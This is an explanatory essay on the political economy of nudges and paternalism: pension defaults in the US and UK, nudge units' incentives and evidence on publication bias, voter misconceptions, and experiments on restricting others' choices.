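In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Labor Department to make it easier for 401(k) plans to hold "alternative" assets, including private equity (stakes in companies that don't trade on a stock exchange), real estate and cryptocurrency. Private equity tends to carry high fees and can be hard to value or sell.

On March 30, 2026, the Labor Department proposed a rule that would give employers legal protection for offering private assets in 401(k) plans if they had considered six factors: performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, benchmarks and complexity. The White House received the final version for review on November 5, according to *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026), but as of November 9 the department had not released the text. Employers could add these assets as options for people who choose their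 own funds. But large asset managers have also spent two years preparing to include them in target-date funds, so people who never chose a fund would hold them too.

The proposal drew thousands of comments, and Sagalow (2026), in *CFPs, asset managers spar over DOL's 401(k) rule*, reported that financial planners and asset managers disagreed over it. Supporters have reasons beyond asset managers' profits. Fewer large companies now sell shares to the public, so a fund limited to public markets misses part of the economy. Antonelli (2026), in *Should you fear private market assets in your 401(k)?*, argued that the rule would give employers clearer legal grounds for considering private investments. Randall (2026), in *Private market allocations in 401(k) plans can lift retirement outcomes*, reported that the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, estimated that private equity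 raised retirement wealth by 13 percent in its model. The institute warned that the schedule for shifting out of stocks might matter more.

A modeled gain depends on the returns and fees that the model assumes. In the fee example, an extra half a percentage point in yearly fees would cancel a gain of 13 percent. There is also little experience to check the model against. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, wrote in *401(k) Plan Investments* that little is known about how much private equity 401(k) plans hold. There is less evidence for private assets as a default than there was for the funds to which the department gave legal protection in 2007. Those funds had a long public record, and they later became cheap.

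### Britain's public pension scheme

Britain went further than the United States by requiring employers to enroll most of their workers in a pension and contribute to it, starting with the largest employers in 2012. The government also set up NEST, a public scheme that must accept any employer, because private providers saw little profit in small firms with low-paid staff.

These providers didn't want NEST to compete for their better-off customers. In 2006 the government proposed letting each saver put up to £5,000 a year into the planned scheme. Insurers and pension funds pressed for a lower limit, and the government settled on £3,600, to rise with earnings. It also barred most transfers into and out of NEST. The government said these limits would keep NEST focused on people the market had neglected. NEST relied on a subsidized government loan, so rivals had some grounds to complain about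 unfair competition. But the limits made the scheme less useful to employers with a mix of low-paid and well-paid staff. A parliamentary committee called for their removal in 2012, and the government lifted them in 2017, after most employers had chosen a provider. The limits are stronger evidence of capture than the American fund rule, because they protected private companies and gave savers nothing.

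The pension industry did not always get what it wanted. In 2013 the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, concluded that competition alone could not keep charges low, because employers choose the scheme but workers pay for it. From April 2015, a year later than first planned, the government capped yearly charges on default funds at 0.75 percent, excluding the costs of buying and selling investments. By 2020 the average charge was about 0.5 percent.

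More recently, the government has wanted default funds to help the British economy grow. In 2023 it exempted some performance fees from the cap, which made it easier for default funds to hold private assets. That July, several large providers agreed to aim for 5 percent of their default funds in unlisted companies by 2030. In May 2025, 17 providers agreed to aim for 10 percent in private assets, with at least half of that in Britain. The government then introduced a pensions bill with a reserve power to require such investments if the voluntary promises failed.

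This kind of capture serves the government's own interest. The government has a use for the money, and most of the savers never chose a fund and may not know about the change. Ministers reply that savers will gain too. Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor in 2023, claimed that his reforms could add more than £1,000 a year to a typical earner's retirement income. Ministers also have a reasonable argument for getting providers to act together. Providers compete for employers mainly on price, so none wants to be the first to pay for costly investments, even if these would earn more after fees. But this argument supports private assets anywhere in the world and gives no reason to hold half of them in Britain. If British assets offered savers the best returns, the government would have less need for a power to make funds hold them.

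### Did defaults displace pension reform?

Chater and Loewenstein think automatic enrollment distracted governments from replacing a bad retirement system. In their view, researchers who looked for better defaults were helping people cope with that system. Until the 1980s, many American employers promised pensions tied to salary. They then found it cheaper to offer 401(k) plans, which leave workers with the risk of saving too little or investing badly. Australia once had even lower retirement savings than the United States, but it made workplace saving compulsory, banned most early withdrawals, and is now among the countries best prepared for retirement.

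The timing weakens this charge, because the shift to 401(k) plans was well under way two decades before the 2006 act. Defaults could at most have delayed a fix. Chater and Loewenstein also concede that they found relatively little lobbying against a return to traditional pensions, and suspect that few firms would gain from one. The fund industry benefits from the present system and pays for research on how to make it work better, but this is weaker evidence of motive than the tobacco companies' own documents.

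Thaler and Sunstein reply that pension reforms in both countries combined nudges with changes to the system. Chater and Loewenstein accept this for Britain, where they call the right to opt out a minor detail next to the duty on employers. In 2005, an official commission proposed automatic enrollment, compulsory employer contributions, a more generous state pension and a later pension age, and Parliament passed versions of all four. Between 2012 and 2023, participation among eligible employees rose from 55 to 88 percent. The nudge seems to have helped the mandate pass, because workers who disliked the scheme could still opt out.

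In the United States, Congress would not even require employers to offer an account that workers could leave, so a compulsory scheme like Australia's had little chance. A default that adds 0.6 percent of income to savings is therefore better than nothing, provided that the fund charges low fees. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that people who first considered a savings default were less willing to raise taxes for Social Security. But the opposition to state-run accounts suggests that American reformers had to overcome organized resistance as well as false hope about defaults. Compulsory saving also doesn't solve the problem of who gets the money. In 2018 Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, found that many workers' compulsory savings had been in badly performing funds for years.

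Chater and Loewenstein are more convincing about what a default leads savers to believe. British contributions started at 2 percent of a band of earnings and reached 8 percent only in 2019, including the employer's share. Many people wrongly think that staying enrolled means they have "ticked the pensions box". Higher defaults might not make them opt out. Choi and colleagues note that opt-outs did not rise significantly as the minimum went up, although by then anyone who left also gave up a larger employer contribution. In 2025 the government revived the commission that had proposed automatic enrollment twenty years earlier, to examine whether people were saving enough.

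## Do nudge units overstate what they achieve?

Some nudges need legislation, such as the law that made British employers enroll their staff in pensions automatically. Most are smaller, like a reworded tax letter, and many come from nudge units. These units usually also report on the success of their own work, and their future funding may depend on the results, so public choice economists would expect them to exaggerate.

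### Niskanen's budget-maximizing bureau

William Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) sets out the best-known economic model of a self-interested agency. Niskanen assumed that officials try to make their agency's budget as large as possible. He argued that pay, power and reputation all grow with the budget, and that even officials who mainly want to serve the public need money to do it. He also assumed that an agency makes the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a whole year's output for a whole year's budget, rather than selling its work by the piece.

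Suppose a government values *Q* trials a year from its nudge unit at *aQ* − *bQ*². Each further trial is worth less than the one before, because the unit does the most useful trials first. Every trial costs *c*. The efficient number is the one at which another trial would be worth exactly what it costs:

*a* − 2*bQ* = *c*, so *Q* = (*a* − *c*) / 2*b*

A unit that wants the largest possible budget keeps adding trials until the whole program is worth only just what it costs:

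*aQ* − *bQ*² = *cQ*, so *Q* = (*a* − *c*) / *b*

This is twice the efficient number. With invented values of £30,000 for *a*, £500 for *b* and £20,000 for *c*, the two outcomes look like this:

| | Efficient unit | Budget-maximizing unit |
|---|---|---|
| Trials a year | 10 | 20 |
| Value to the government | £250,000 | £400,000 |
| Cost | £200,000 | £400,000 |
| Net gain | £50,000 | £0 |

The twentieth trial is worth about £10,000, half its cost. The government would be equally well off closing the unit or accepting the whole package.

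Output doubles only if *a* is less than 2*c*. If a trial cost £10,000 instead, the efficient number would be 20, but the unit would stop at 30 rather than 40, because the government puts no value on a thirty-first trial. The unit could then get £450,000 for work that costs £300,000, a difference Niskanen called "fat".

The unit can only do this if the government doesn't know its costs. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* describes how the bureau exaggerates what a smaller program would cost. Miller and Moe objected that legislators need not be so passive. In their bargaining model, officials who want large budgets do not always produce too much, because the outcome depends on how the legislature oversees them. Other political scientists argued that Congress does control its agencies. According to adambrown.info's *Bureaucrats and politicians*, Niskanen himself later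 revised his assumption, deciding that officials care about their discretionary budget, the money left over once the agency has paid for its work. That version predicts padded costs more than excess output.

A new nudge unit fits the original model badly because it is tiny and a minister can close it with little resistance. Niskanen expected new agencies to watch their costs closely, but he also expected their officials to spend much of their time promoting their work. If we extend his reasoning to a small team that has to prove its worth, self-interest should lead it to choose easy trials that are likely to succeed quickly, and to report the results favorably.

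### The British team becomes a consultancy

The British government set up the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) in the Cabinet Office in July 2010 and planned a review after two years that could close it. By then, according to BIT's *Annual update 2010–11* (2011), the team had to transform two major areas of policy, spread understanding of behavioral methods across government, and earn at least ten times its cost. Research Professional News' *Government nudge team faces sunset review* (2012) reports that the team's own steering board was to carry out the review. The board had also agreed the team's priorities, so it would partly be judging its own decisions.

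The Behavioural Insights Team cost about £500,000 a year, according to Research Live's *Behavioural Insight Team yet to win converts, finds NAO*, and needed to produce benefits of about £5 million a year. Its first update claimed far more. Letters telling people that most of their neighbors had already paid their taxes had raised payment rates by about 15 percentage points. The team estimated that if the tax authority used the letters nationally, collectors would have time to bring in another £30 million a year, and £160 million would arrive about six weeks early. Most of that £160 million is money the government would have received anyway, and at an interest rate of 3 percent, getting it six weeks early is worth a little over half a million pounds. Both estimates assumed a national rollout that had not yet happened.

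The update also listed a promise by food companies to cut salt, and put the benefit at around 4,500 lives saved a year. The promise was part of the Public Health Responsibility Deal. The team counted the full benefit of the target, although companies had not yet met it and might have met it without the deal.

During 2011 the team moved staff from health and consumer policy to crime and to fraud, debt and error. The team said that its steering board had asked for the change and that its work on health and consumers was done. Its savings target also gave everyone involved a reason to favor work on unpaid tax, because the government already sends letters to people who owe tax and can soon count the money that comes in.

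In February 2014 the government turned the team into a company owned jointly by the Cabinet Office, the employees and Nesta, an innovation charity. The announcement, *‘Nudge Unit’ forming mutual joint venture* (2014), said that the company could now sell its services to any British public body, to charities and to foreign governments. The Independent reported that ministers agreed to publish details of the sale only after the National Audit Office raised concerns. In December 2021 Nesta bought the remaining 70 percent of the company for £15.4 million. The Behavioural Insights Team reported that £6.6 million of this went to the Cabinet Office and the rest to an employee trust and individual shareholders. By then the team of seven had become a consultancy with over 250 staff and a turnover of more than £20 million, according to Nesta.

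Niskanen had recommended a similar arrangement, in which governments pay private firms for services and keep only the offices that review and award the contracts. But Miller and Moe doubted that privatization would necessarily help, and BIT's case shows one reason for doubt. A consultancy must please its customers, and a customer who runs a government program would usually like to hear that it works. Nesta's *Annual report and accounts* (2025) shows how much BIT depends on its customers. Nesta cut its valuation of BIT by £4.4 million in the year to March 2024, citing staff turnover and the economic climate, and raised it by £0.8 million the following year, after BIT won new contracts.

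### The American teams

Under President Obama, the White House had a Social and Behavioral Sciences Team. In 2015 he ordered federal agencies to apply behavioral science to their programs and, where possible, to test the results. The team's core was the Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES), based in the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. The White House team ended after the change of president in 2017, but OES continued. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, agencies came to OES for fast, cheap projects such as redesigning a letter, and OES posted all of them online.

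OES also survived the 2025 federal staff cuts, which hit evaluators hard. Data Foundation reported that the government had eliminated the evaluation units at its foreign aid and personnel agencies, and the Small Business Administration had removed its entire evaluation staff. GSA's *Capacity Assessment for Evaluation and Evidence Building* (2025), based on interviews from that spring, describes OES as the agency's central evaluation office. In early 2026, a federal web page, *General Services Administration*, still named an OES director as GSA's evaluation officer.

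Much of OES's work for GSA itself now has little to do with nudges. Of the 21 evaluations of GSA programs it completed between 2022 and 2025, 13 were descriptive and only four measured outcomes or impact. The same interviews suggest that an honest evaluator may struggle to find officials willing to work with it. One official said that some colleagues were reluctant because they feared outsiders would judge their programs.

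### What two units' complete records showed

OES and BIT's North American office, which worked mainly for American cities, kept a record of every trial they ran from 2015 onward. They gave the results to Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who could then make the first comparison between nudge units and academic research. Linos was not a complete outsider, because she had earlier led research at the BIT office.

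DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, started with 165 trials, 87 percent of which had never appeared in an academic paper. They kept the 126 randomized trials that had a proper control group and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person got vaccinated, and left out trials that paid people or changed a default. In a typical trial, a city sent some residents a postcard encouraging them to repair their homes. For comparison, DellaVigna and Linos applied the same rules to the trials in two earlier reviews of published research and were left with 26.

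| | Two nudge units | Academic journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 126 | 26 |
| People | 23 million | 505,000 |
| Average share who acted without a nudge | 17.3% | 26.0% |
| Average gain from a nudge | 1.4 points | 8.7 points |
| The same gain as a relative increase | 8.0% | 33.4% |
| Typical number of people who got each nudge | 10,006 | 484 |
| Smallest gain a typical trial could reliably detect | 0.8 points | 6.3 points |

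DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap between 1.4 and 8.7 points to selective publication, the tendency for studies with large or statistically significant results to be published more often than others. Small trials make the problem worse. Suppose a nudge truly raises sign-ups by 2 points. In a trial of the typical published size, the measured gain must reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant, and most such trials will fall short. If researchers shelve those and journals publish the rest, every published trial will report more than double the true effect. In a trial of the size that nudge units run, a gain of about 0.6 points is already significant, so a trial of the same nudge will nearly always produce a significant result, and one close to the true effect.

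The published papers showed signs of selective publication. The strongest result fell just above the usual threshold for significance in nine of them and just below it in only two. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result was ten times less likely to be published than one with a significant result. They calculated that without this selection, the average gain in the journals would have been about 3.9 points. Most of the remaining gap came from differences between the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person, redesigned the choice itself, or studied environmental behavior, where effects tend to be larger. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) had concluded that selective publication could account for the whole gap.

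Before publishing, the researchers also asked people to guess the results. The median nudge practitioner expected the units' trials to show a gain of 1.95 points, close to the true figure, while the median academic expected 4.0. Only 28 practitioners took part, but nothing in their answers suggests that staff believed in inflated effects. They also greatly underestimated the gains in the published trials.

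The nudge units' officials kept full and accurate records even though they had budgets to defend, while the professors we might have trusted to check them produced the inflated average. Public choice economics can explain this, because professors also have careers to look after. A journal article can earn a professor promotion, and null results are hard to publish. The nudge units wrote a report on every trial, whatever the result. Sixteen of the 126 trials did become academic papers, and significant results were again overrepresented among them. Selection for publication therefore seems to have affected the units' work too, but the trials were so large that it did not inflate the average effect.

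The records also count against the prediction that nudge units would seek quick wins, because the units' trials, especially those of OES, tended to follow people for longer than academic trials did.

An average gain of 1.4 points is small but useful. If a city already sends a reminder to 100,000 people, new wording with that effect gets another 1,400 of them to act at almost no extra cost. But few nudges perform like the average. In the 2020 version, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that about 78 percent of the units' trials came from a group with an average gain of only 0.34 points, and the rest from a group with an average of about 5. A unit that describes only its best trials can therefore mislead readers even if it reports each one accurately.

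### The dispute over the average nudge

The same month DellaVigna and Linos's paper appeared in print, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published a much larger review of academic research on nudges, covering more than 200 studies and two million participants. After correcting an early version of the paper, they reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If 17 percent of people would act without a nudge, an effect of that size raises the share by about 15 percentage points. They also found signs of selective publication but did not adjust their main estimate for it.

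Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same data later that year in a reply titled "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias", using methods that estimate how many weak results are missing. Their corrected average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from 0 to 0.14.

Maier and colleagues' estimate is close to that of DellaVigna and Linos, although the title of their paper seems to contradict DellaVigna and Linos, who found a small gain that was very unlikely to be due to chance. An effect of 0.04 standard deviations amounts to between 1 and 1.5 percentage points when 17 percent of people would have acted anyway, which is about what the two nudge units measured. The nudge units could distinguish such a small effect from zero because they had huge samples and no missing trials, while Maier and colleagues could not because they had to infer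 it from a distorted literature.

Neither average is much help in judging a particular policy. Mertens and colleagues pooled studies of defaults, labels and reminders, and found that changes to the structure of a choice worked better than information did. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely, so some of the nudges probably work well. A minister deciding on a pension default can learn more from pension research than from an average that includes studies of cafeteria menus.

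### Which nudges did cities adopt?

A successful trial helps the public only if the government keeps using what it tested. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 trials that BIT's North American office had run with 30 American cities. They asked each city department, often several times over a year, whether it had used the tested wording since the trial. The cities had adopted a nudge after only 27 percent of the trials.

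Trial results made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. Cities adopted the nudge after 25 percent of the trials in which it seemed to backfire, 25 percent of those with a positive result that could have been chance, and 30 percent of those with a clear success. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins 2024) highlights the small gap between the first and last of these figures. Adoption was higher for nudges with larger effects, rising from 17 percent in the bottom third of trials to 36 percent in the top third, but with so few trials this difference could be chance.

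Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities kept the new wording in 14 of 21 such cases, but kept only 6 of the 52 messages that they and BIT had created for a trial. Cost doesn't seem to be the reason, since the gap was about as large for emails, which are almost free to send. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia. A clerk who sends out a parking notice every month will go on sending the new version, but nobody has the job of sending a message that existed only for an experiment. The researchers and BIT staff who forecast the results had expected the opposite pattern.

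These cities had volunteered to work with a nudge unit and had helped design the messages, so adoption may be even lower elsewhere. This matters for claims like the one in BIT's first update, which assumed the whole country would use its tax letters. A unit that added up the benefits of all its trials as though every city had adopted the nudge would overstate its total achievement almost fourfold, if adoption had little to do with how well each nudge worked.

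### What is left of the charge

The evidence shows that two nudge units, OES and BIT's North American office, did not hide their failures from researchers. OES also publishes its results, while BIT's North American office kept its full registry internal. But these two may not be typical of the more than 200 such units around the world, because a unit that opens its files to outsiders is probably more honest than one that doesn't. DellaVigna and Linos also examined only about four years of trials from one BIT office, while BIT as a whole had run more than 700 trials by 2021.

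A unit that chooses its own examples naturally prefers impressive ones. The Behavioural Insights Team reported in one annual update that a one-page "pension passport" led to a tenfold increase in the proportion of savers who visited a government guidance website. In another, it reported a 43 percent rise in payment rates among the largest tax debtors. Both figures may be correct, but a tenfold increase could mean a rise from 1 percent to 10 percent or from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, and visiting a website does not necessarily lead to a better pension. Early results can also mislead, as they did with automatic enrollment.

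The largest claims are the hardest to check. *Finding the unicorns* (Civil Service Quarterly, 2019) defined a policy "unicorn" as one with an impact of more than £1 billion, and credited behavioral science if the policy was very unlikely to have happened without it. Randomized trials can't settle that question, because there is no comparable Britain without a nudge unit. By contrast, one experiment with reworded tax letters compared people who got the new letters with people who didn't. The new letters brought forward more than £9 million in 23 days, according to the University of Liverpool.

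Nudge units have mostly worked on easy subjects, as the budget motive predicts. Only one of the 165 American trials tested a default, although defaults tend to have larger effects than letters. Randomized trials are generally easier to run on policies aimed at individuals, since a government can send people different letters but can't easily give them different tax laws. Yet the units' staff did not seem to prefer modest projects. They typically rated their trials 3 out of 5 for closeness to the design they had wanted, while most academics answered 4 or 5, because the units' government partners had imposed tighter limits. This seems to fit Miller and Moe's account, in which an agency's overseers shape its work, better than Niskanen's, in which the agency dictates terms to them.

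BIT's growth from seven people to a £20 million business fits Niskanen's model, but we would see the same growth if governments simply found its services useful. Niskanen himself thought that agencies with competitors would be relatively efficient. Competition for contracts should make a consultancy cheaper and quicker, but its reports will become more candid only if customers value candor. The cities that adopted failed nudges almost as often as successful ones gave little sign of valuing it.

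A government that hires a nudge unit could require it to register every trial in advance and publish every result. OES's rules already come close to requiring this. The requirement would cost little, but officials whose programs looked worse as a result might not hire the unit again.

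## What do voters want from paternalist policy?

Companies and agencies can distort policies that voters would have liked, but voters can also demand bad policies. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan (2008) argued that popular misconceptions do more to prevent sound economic policy than special interests or lobbying. If he is right, a government that ignored every lobbyist could still ban or tax the wrong things.

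### Cheap beliefs

Downs's rationally ignorant voter has no reason to study policy. If ignorance were the only problem, voters' errors might cancel out, because some would overestimate a danger and others underestimate it. But in Cato Unbound's *Majority Fools*, Caplan points out that people are often confident about subjects they have barely studied, get angry when contradicted, and tend to make the same mistakes. He thinks this is because some beliefs are pleasant to hold. Blaming foreigners for a weak economy, for example, feels better than blaming ourselves. Caplan calls his theory rational irrationality, because people indulge in such beliefs when doing so does them little harm.

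Suppose a false belief gives someone 10 cents' worth of pleasure, and acting on it would cost her $1,000. She has a strong reason to give the belief up if it is about her own drinking. But if it is about a law, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, voting on the belief costs her only a tenth of a cent on average, so she keeps it. When most voters do the same, the law passes and each of them loses $1,000.

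Caplan's main example is immigration policy. In a 1996 survey, 47 percent of the American public called "too many immigrants" a major reason the economy was not doing better, while 80 percent of economists said it was not a reason at all. Differences in income, job security, gender and race explained little of the overall gap between the two groups' economic beliefs. Caplan concludes that politicians restrict immigration because voters reward them for it, whether or not they share the voters' beliefs.

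The survey shows that many voters hold a belief that most economists reject, but it doesn't show that they hold it because it is pleasant. Schnellenbach and Schubert note that the psychology behind such beliefs remains unclear. Voters may also want less immigration for non-economic reasons. Donald Wittman, an economist who defends democracy's efficiency, argued that voters with accurate expectations would not keep accepting wasteful policies, so preventing any remaining waste would probably cost more than tolerating it. Caplan replies that voters have little reason to form accurate expectations.

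Caplan's theory also doesn't predict which way voters will err about alcohol laws. A voter may enjoy believing that a ban would end alcoholism, or that her favorite drink does no harm.

### Vivid risks

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how this habit can spread alarm through a society in what they call an availability cascade. After a striking event, some people say that a danger is serious. Others, who know little about it, believe them and repeat the claim. Some who have doubts keep quiet or join in to avoid disapproval. The more people talk about the danger, the more easily examples come to mind and the more likely it seems. Activists, companies and officials try to start cascades that suit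 them. For instance, environmental groups publicize toxic disasters, and companies that want to limit lawsuits publicize unusually large damage awards.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a dump where a company had buried about 20,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 the leaking waste became national news, and the government began to move families out. Two years later Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up toxic sites across the country. Hamilton and Viscusi (1999) studied 150 Superfund sites and found that at most of them the cleanup cost more than $100 million for each cancer case it prevented. Cleanups have other benefits, such as cleaner groundwater, but a government could save far more lives by spending that money elsewhere.

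Vivid descriptions of a risk can also make people ignore how likely it is. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) vividly described the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water and asked people what they would pay to remove it. A tenfold difference in the risk did not affect their answers.

Superfund protects people from other people's waste, so it isn't paternalist. The response to the American vaping scare of 2019 comes closer. An outbreak of lung injuries put more than 2,800 people in the hospital and killed 68. Massachusetts suspended sales of all vaping products, including nicotine e-cigarettes, and later that year permanently banned flavored ones. Investigators linked most of the injuries to an additive in illicit cannabis products, which the new law did not address. But a sharp rise in teenage vaping also gave legislators a better reason for the ban.

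A cascade can also draw attention to a danger that deserves it. Kuran and Sunstein cite the campaign against smoking as an example and accept that such campaigns can overcome public apathy about a neglected problem. They propose protecting civil servants from sudden public pressure and giving everyone easy access to scientific information about risks.

### Forgetting that other people will adjust

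Voters may also know how people behave now but fail to foresee how a new rule would change that behavior. In *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) tested this in a laboratory. Participants played a game for money and voted on whether to change its payoffs. The payoffs below are invented but create the same kind of problem. Two players each choose to cooperate or be selfish, and they vote on a $4 fine for being selfish.

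| | Player's payoff without the fine | Player's payoff with the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $8 | $8 |
| Player is selfish, other cooperates | $10 | $6 |
| Player cooperates, other is selfish | $2 | $2 |
| Both are selfish | $4 | $0 |

Without the fine, each player earns more by being selfish, whatever the other does, so both end up with $4. With the fine, each earns more by cooperating, so both end up with $8 and nobody pays the fine. But a voter who assumes the other player will stay selfish expects at most $2 with the fine, so she votes against it.

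In an experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, a majority rejected reforms of this kind. Participants also supported harmful changes that would have benefited them only if nobody had changed their behavior in response. They underestimated how much a new rule would change other people's behavior, and this mistake caused some of the bad votes.

Policymakers may be able to design policies that appeal even to voters who make this mistake. In an experiment reported in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026), only 27.5 percent of participants supported a tax that would have left the group better off. Support rose to 41.7 percent when the researchers added incentives that look attractive even to people who expect no one else to change. A policy made up only of such incentives won 70 percent support. Most of the difference in support came from participants with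 mistaken expectations.

People in these games harm one another, whereas paternalist policies mostly concern harm to oneself. Voters could still make the same mistake about both. A voter considering a soda tax may expect her usual drink to cost more and forget that companies may remove sugar to avoid the tax, as many did in Britain. A voter considering an alcohol ban may overlook smuggling. The mistake can therefore lead to too little paternalism as well as too much.

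### Choosing for strangers

Some people restrict others simply because they disapprove of what those others would choose. In *What Motivates Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020), 303 participants at the University of Cologne decided which options a stranger would have. One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €2 today plus €9 in six months; or €4 today plus €2 in six months. Participants could remove options as long as they left at least one. They could also advise against an option without removing it. These decisions did not affect their own pay.

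Across the menus, participants removed the least patient option 33 percent of the time and the most patient one 5 percent of the time. About 38 percent of participants never removed anything. Those who restricted the stranger's choice said 65 percent of the time that the shorter menu was better for the stranger, and 26 percent of the time that it was worse.

People who imposed these restrictions seem to have disapproved of impatience in general, though a behavioral economist might defend the restrictions as protection against present bias. To test that defense, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed every payment by a week, so that no option offered immediate money. People then restricted choices at least as often as before.

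Ambuehl and colleagues also distinguish between two ways of judging what is good for a stranger. Impatient people might assume that the stranger shares their weakness and needs protection, in which case they would impose stricter limits than patient people. Or people might want strangers to live up to the ideals they hold for themselves, in which case the more patient would be stricter. The results fit the second explanation. Among participants who restricted choices at all, the most patient let strangers take about €1 less right away than the least patient did, out of a maximum of around €5.

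These participants paid some attention to what strangers wanted. They placed stricter limits on impatient people who regretted their impatience than on those who were happy with it. But they overestimated how similar strangers were to themselves. Among the most patient quarter of those who restricted choices, 29.5 percent underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9 percent of the least patient quarter.

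The experiment involved small sums and mostly students, but the participants' views on real policies followed a similar pattern. Ambuehl and colleagues asked 403 people in Germany about new or higher taxes in Switzerland, which they would not have to pay. Eighty-four percent favored a higher tobacco tax, 72 percent a tax on sugary drinks and 54 percent a higher alcohol tax. Smokers were less supportive of the tobacco tax, and frequent binge drinkers were less supportive of the alcohol tax. People who imposed more patience in the laboratory tended to be more supportive of all three taxes. Differences in knowledge about health may explain part of the gap between smokers and others, but they are unlikely to explain the link between laboratory choices and support for the taxes.

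### Which nudges do people approve of?

Cass Sunstein, Lucia Reisch and others have asked people in more than a dozen countries whether they approve of particular nudges. *Do Europeans Like Nudges?* (Reisch and Sunstein, 2016) covered Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Britain. Later surveys added countries such as Australia, Brazil, China, Japan and South Korea. Majorities generally approved of nudges that gave information, such as calorie labels, and of many defaults. Approval was highest in China and South Korea and lower in Denmark, Hungary and Japan. Europeans mostly rejected a default that would take a donation to the Red Cross from taxpayers who did not opt out. They seem to dislike defaults that take money from inattentive people for causes those people may not support.

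People give up nothing by approving of a nudge in a survey, and these surveys rarely asked them to weigh it against anything else. The questions also tended not to name a political party. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, showed how much a political cue can change the answer. They described a type of nudge, illustrated it with a liberal or a conservative goal, and then asked people to set the example aside and judge the technique in general. In one of their four experiments, they instead told participants that one of two presidents' administrations had enforced the 2006 law that encouraged automatic enrollment in pensions, when in fact both had enforced it.

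| Participants | Examples or sponsors compared | Estimated bias of very liberal participants | Estimated bias of very conservative participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 American adults | Various liberal and conservative goals | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 355 American adults | Obama and Bush administrations | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 107 state and local officials | Food assistance and tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 48 mayors | Safe sex and intelligent design | 0.86 | 1.00 |

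The biases are measured in standard deviations. In every case, people favored the nudge linked to their own side. The sample of mayors was so small that their result could be due to chance, but these experiments give no sign that experience in government removes the bias. When Tannenbaum and colleagues left out the political examples, liberals and conservatives rated the nudges about equally. People who distrusted government intervention liked nudges less, but this objection on principle had only about a third as much effect as partisan objection.

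A politician can't count on the high approval that surveys find for nudges in general, because real proposals have specific sponsors and goals. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that governments show how the same technique can serve both liberal and conservative goals.

### Votes on soda, smoking and social media

American votes on soda taxes have gone both ways. In 2014, 76 percent of voters in Berkeley, California, approved one, and in 2024 voters made it permanent. Voters in Santa Fe, New Mexico, rejected a soda tax in 2017, although the city had promised to spend the money on preschools. In 2018, Washington State voters banned new local taxes on food and drink after a campaign that soda companies funded with about $20 million, while Oregon voters rejected a similar ban. It is hard to tell from these results what voters think of paternalism, because they were also voting on how to spend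 the revenue and whether the tax was fair to the poor, and companies had paid for much of the campaigning.

Measures to protect young people are often more popular. In a YouGov poll in November 2024, 77 percent of Australians supported banning children under 16 from social media. Parliament passed the ban that month, and it took effect in December 2025. A review of 200 studies of public attitudes to health policy (Diepeveen and colleagues, 2013) found the same preference for protecting the young. People were also more supportive of mild measures, measures already in force, and limits on things they didn't do themselves.

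In 2022 New Zealand passed a law that would have permanently banned the sale of tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later, none of whom were old enough to vote at the time.

### Do voters restrict others or themselves?

These results are consistent with a majority imposing its tastes on a minority. Most adults in rich countries don't smoke, so a cigarette tax costs them nothing and may lower their other taxes. In Cologne, patient and impatient participants were about equally likely to restrict a stranger's choices, but the patient ones set stricter limits. Voters may sincerely believe they are helping without knowing what the people they restrict would want on reflection.

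But some people want limits on their own behavior. Hersch (2005) found that American smokers who wanted to quit were more likely than other smokers to support restrictions on smoking in public. This is consistent with the German results, because smokers can be less supportive than nonsmokers on average even if those who want to quit favor restrictions. Gruber and Mullainathan (2005) found that higher cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada seemed to make people who were likely to smoke happier, as we would expect if the taxes helped them resist cigarettes when they had failed to do so alone.

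People can also bind themselves without a law, but few do. In an experiment in the Philippines, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 percent signed up. The offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test by about 3 percentage points. Perhaps most smokers don't want to be bound, or they doubt they could quit and don't want to lose their savings. A tax avoids the second problem because smokers don't have to sign up for it.

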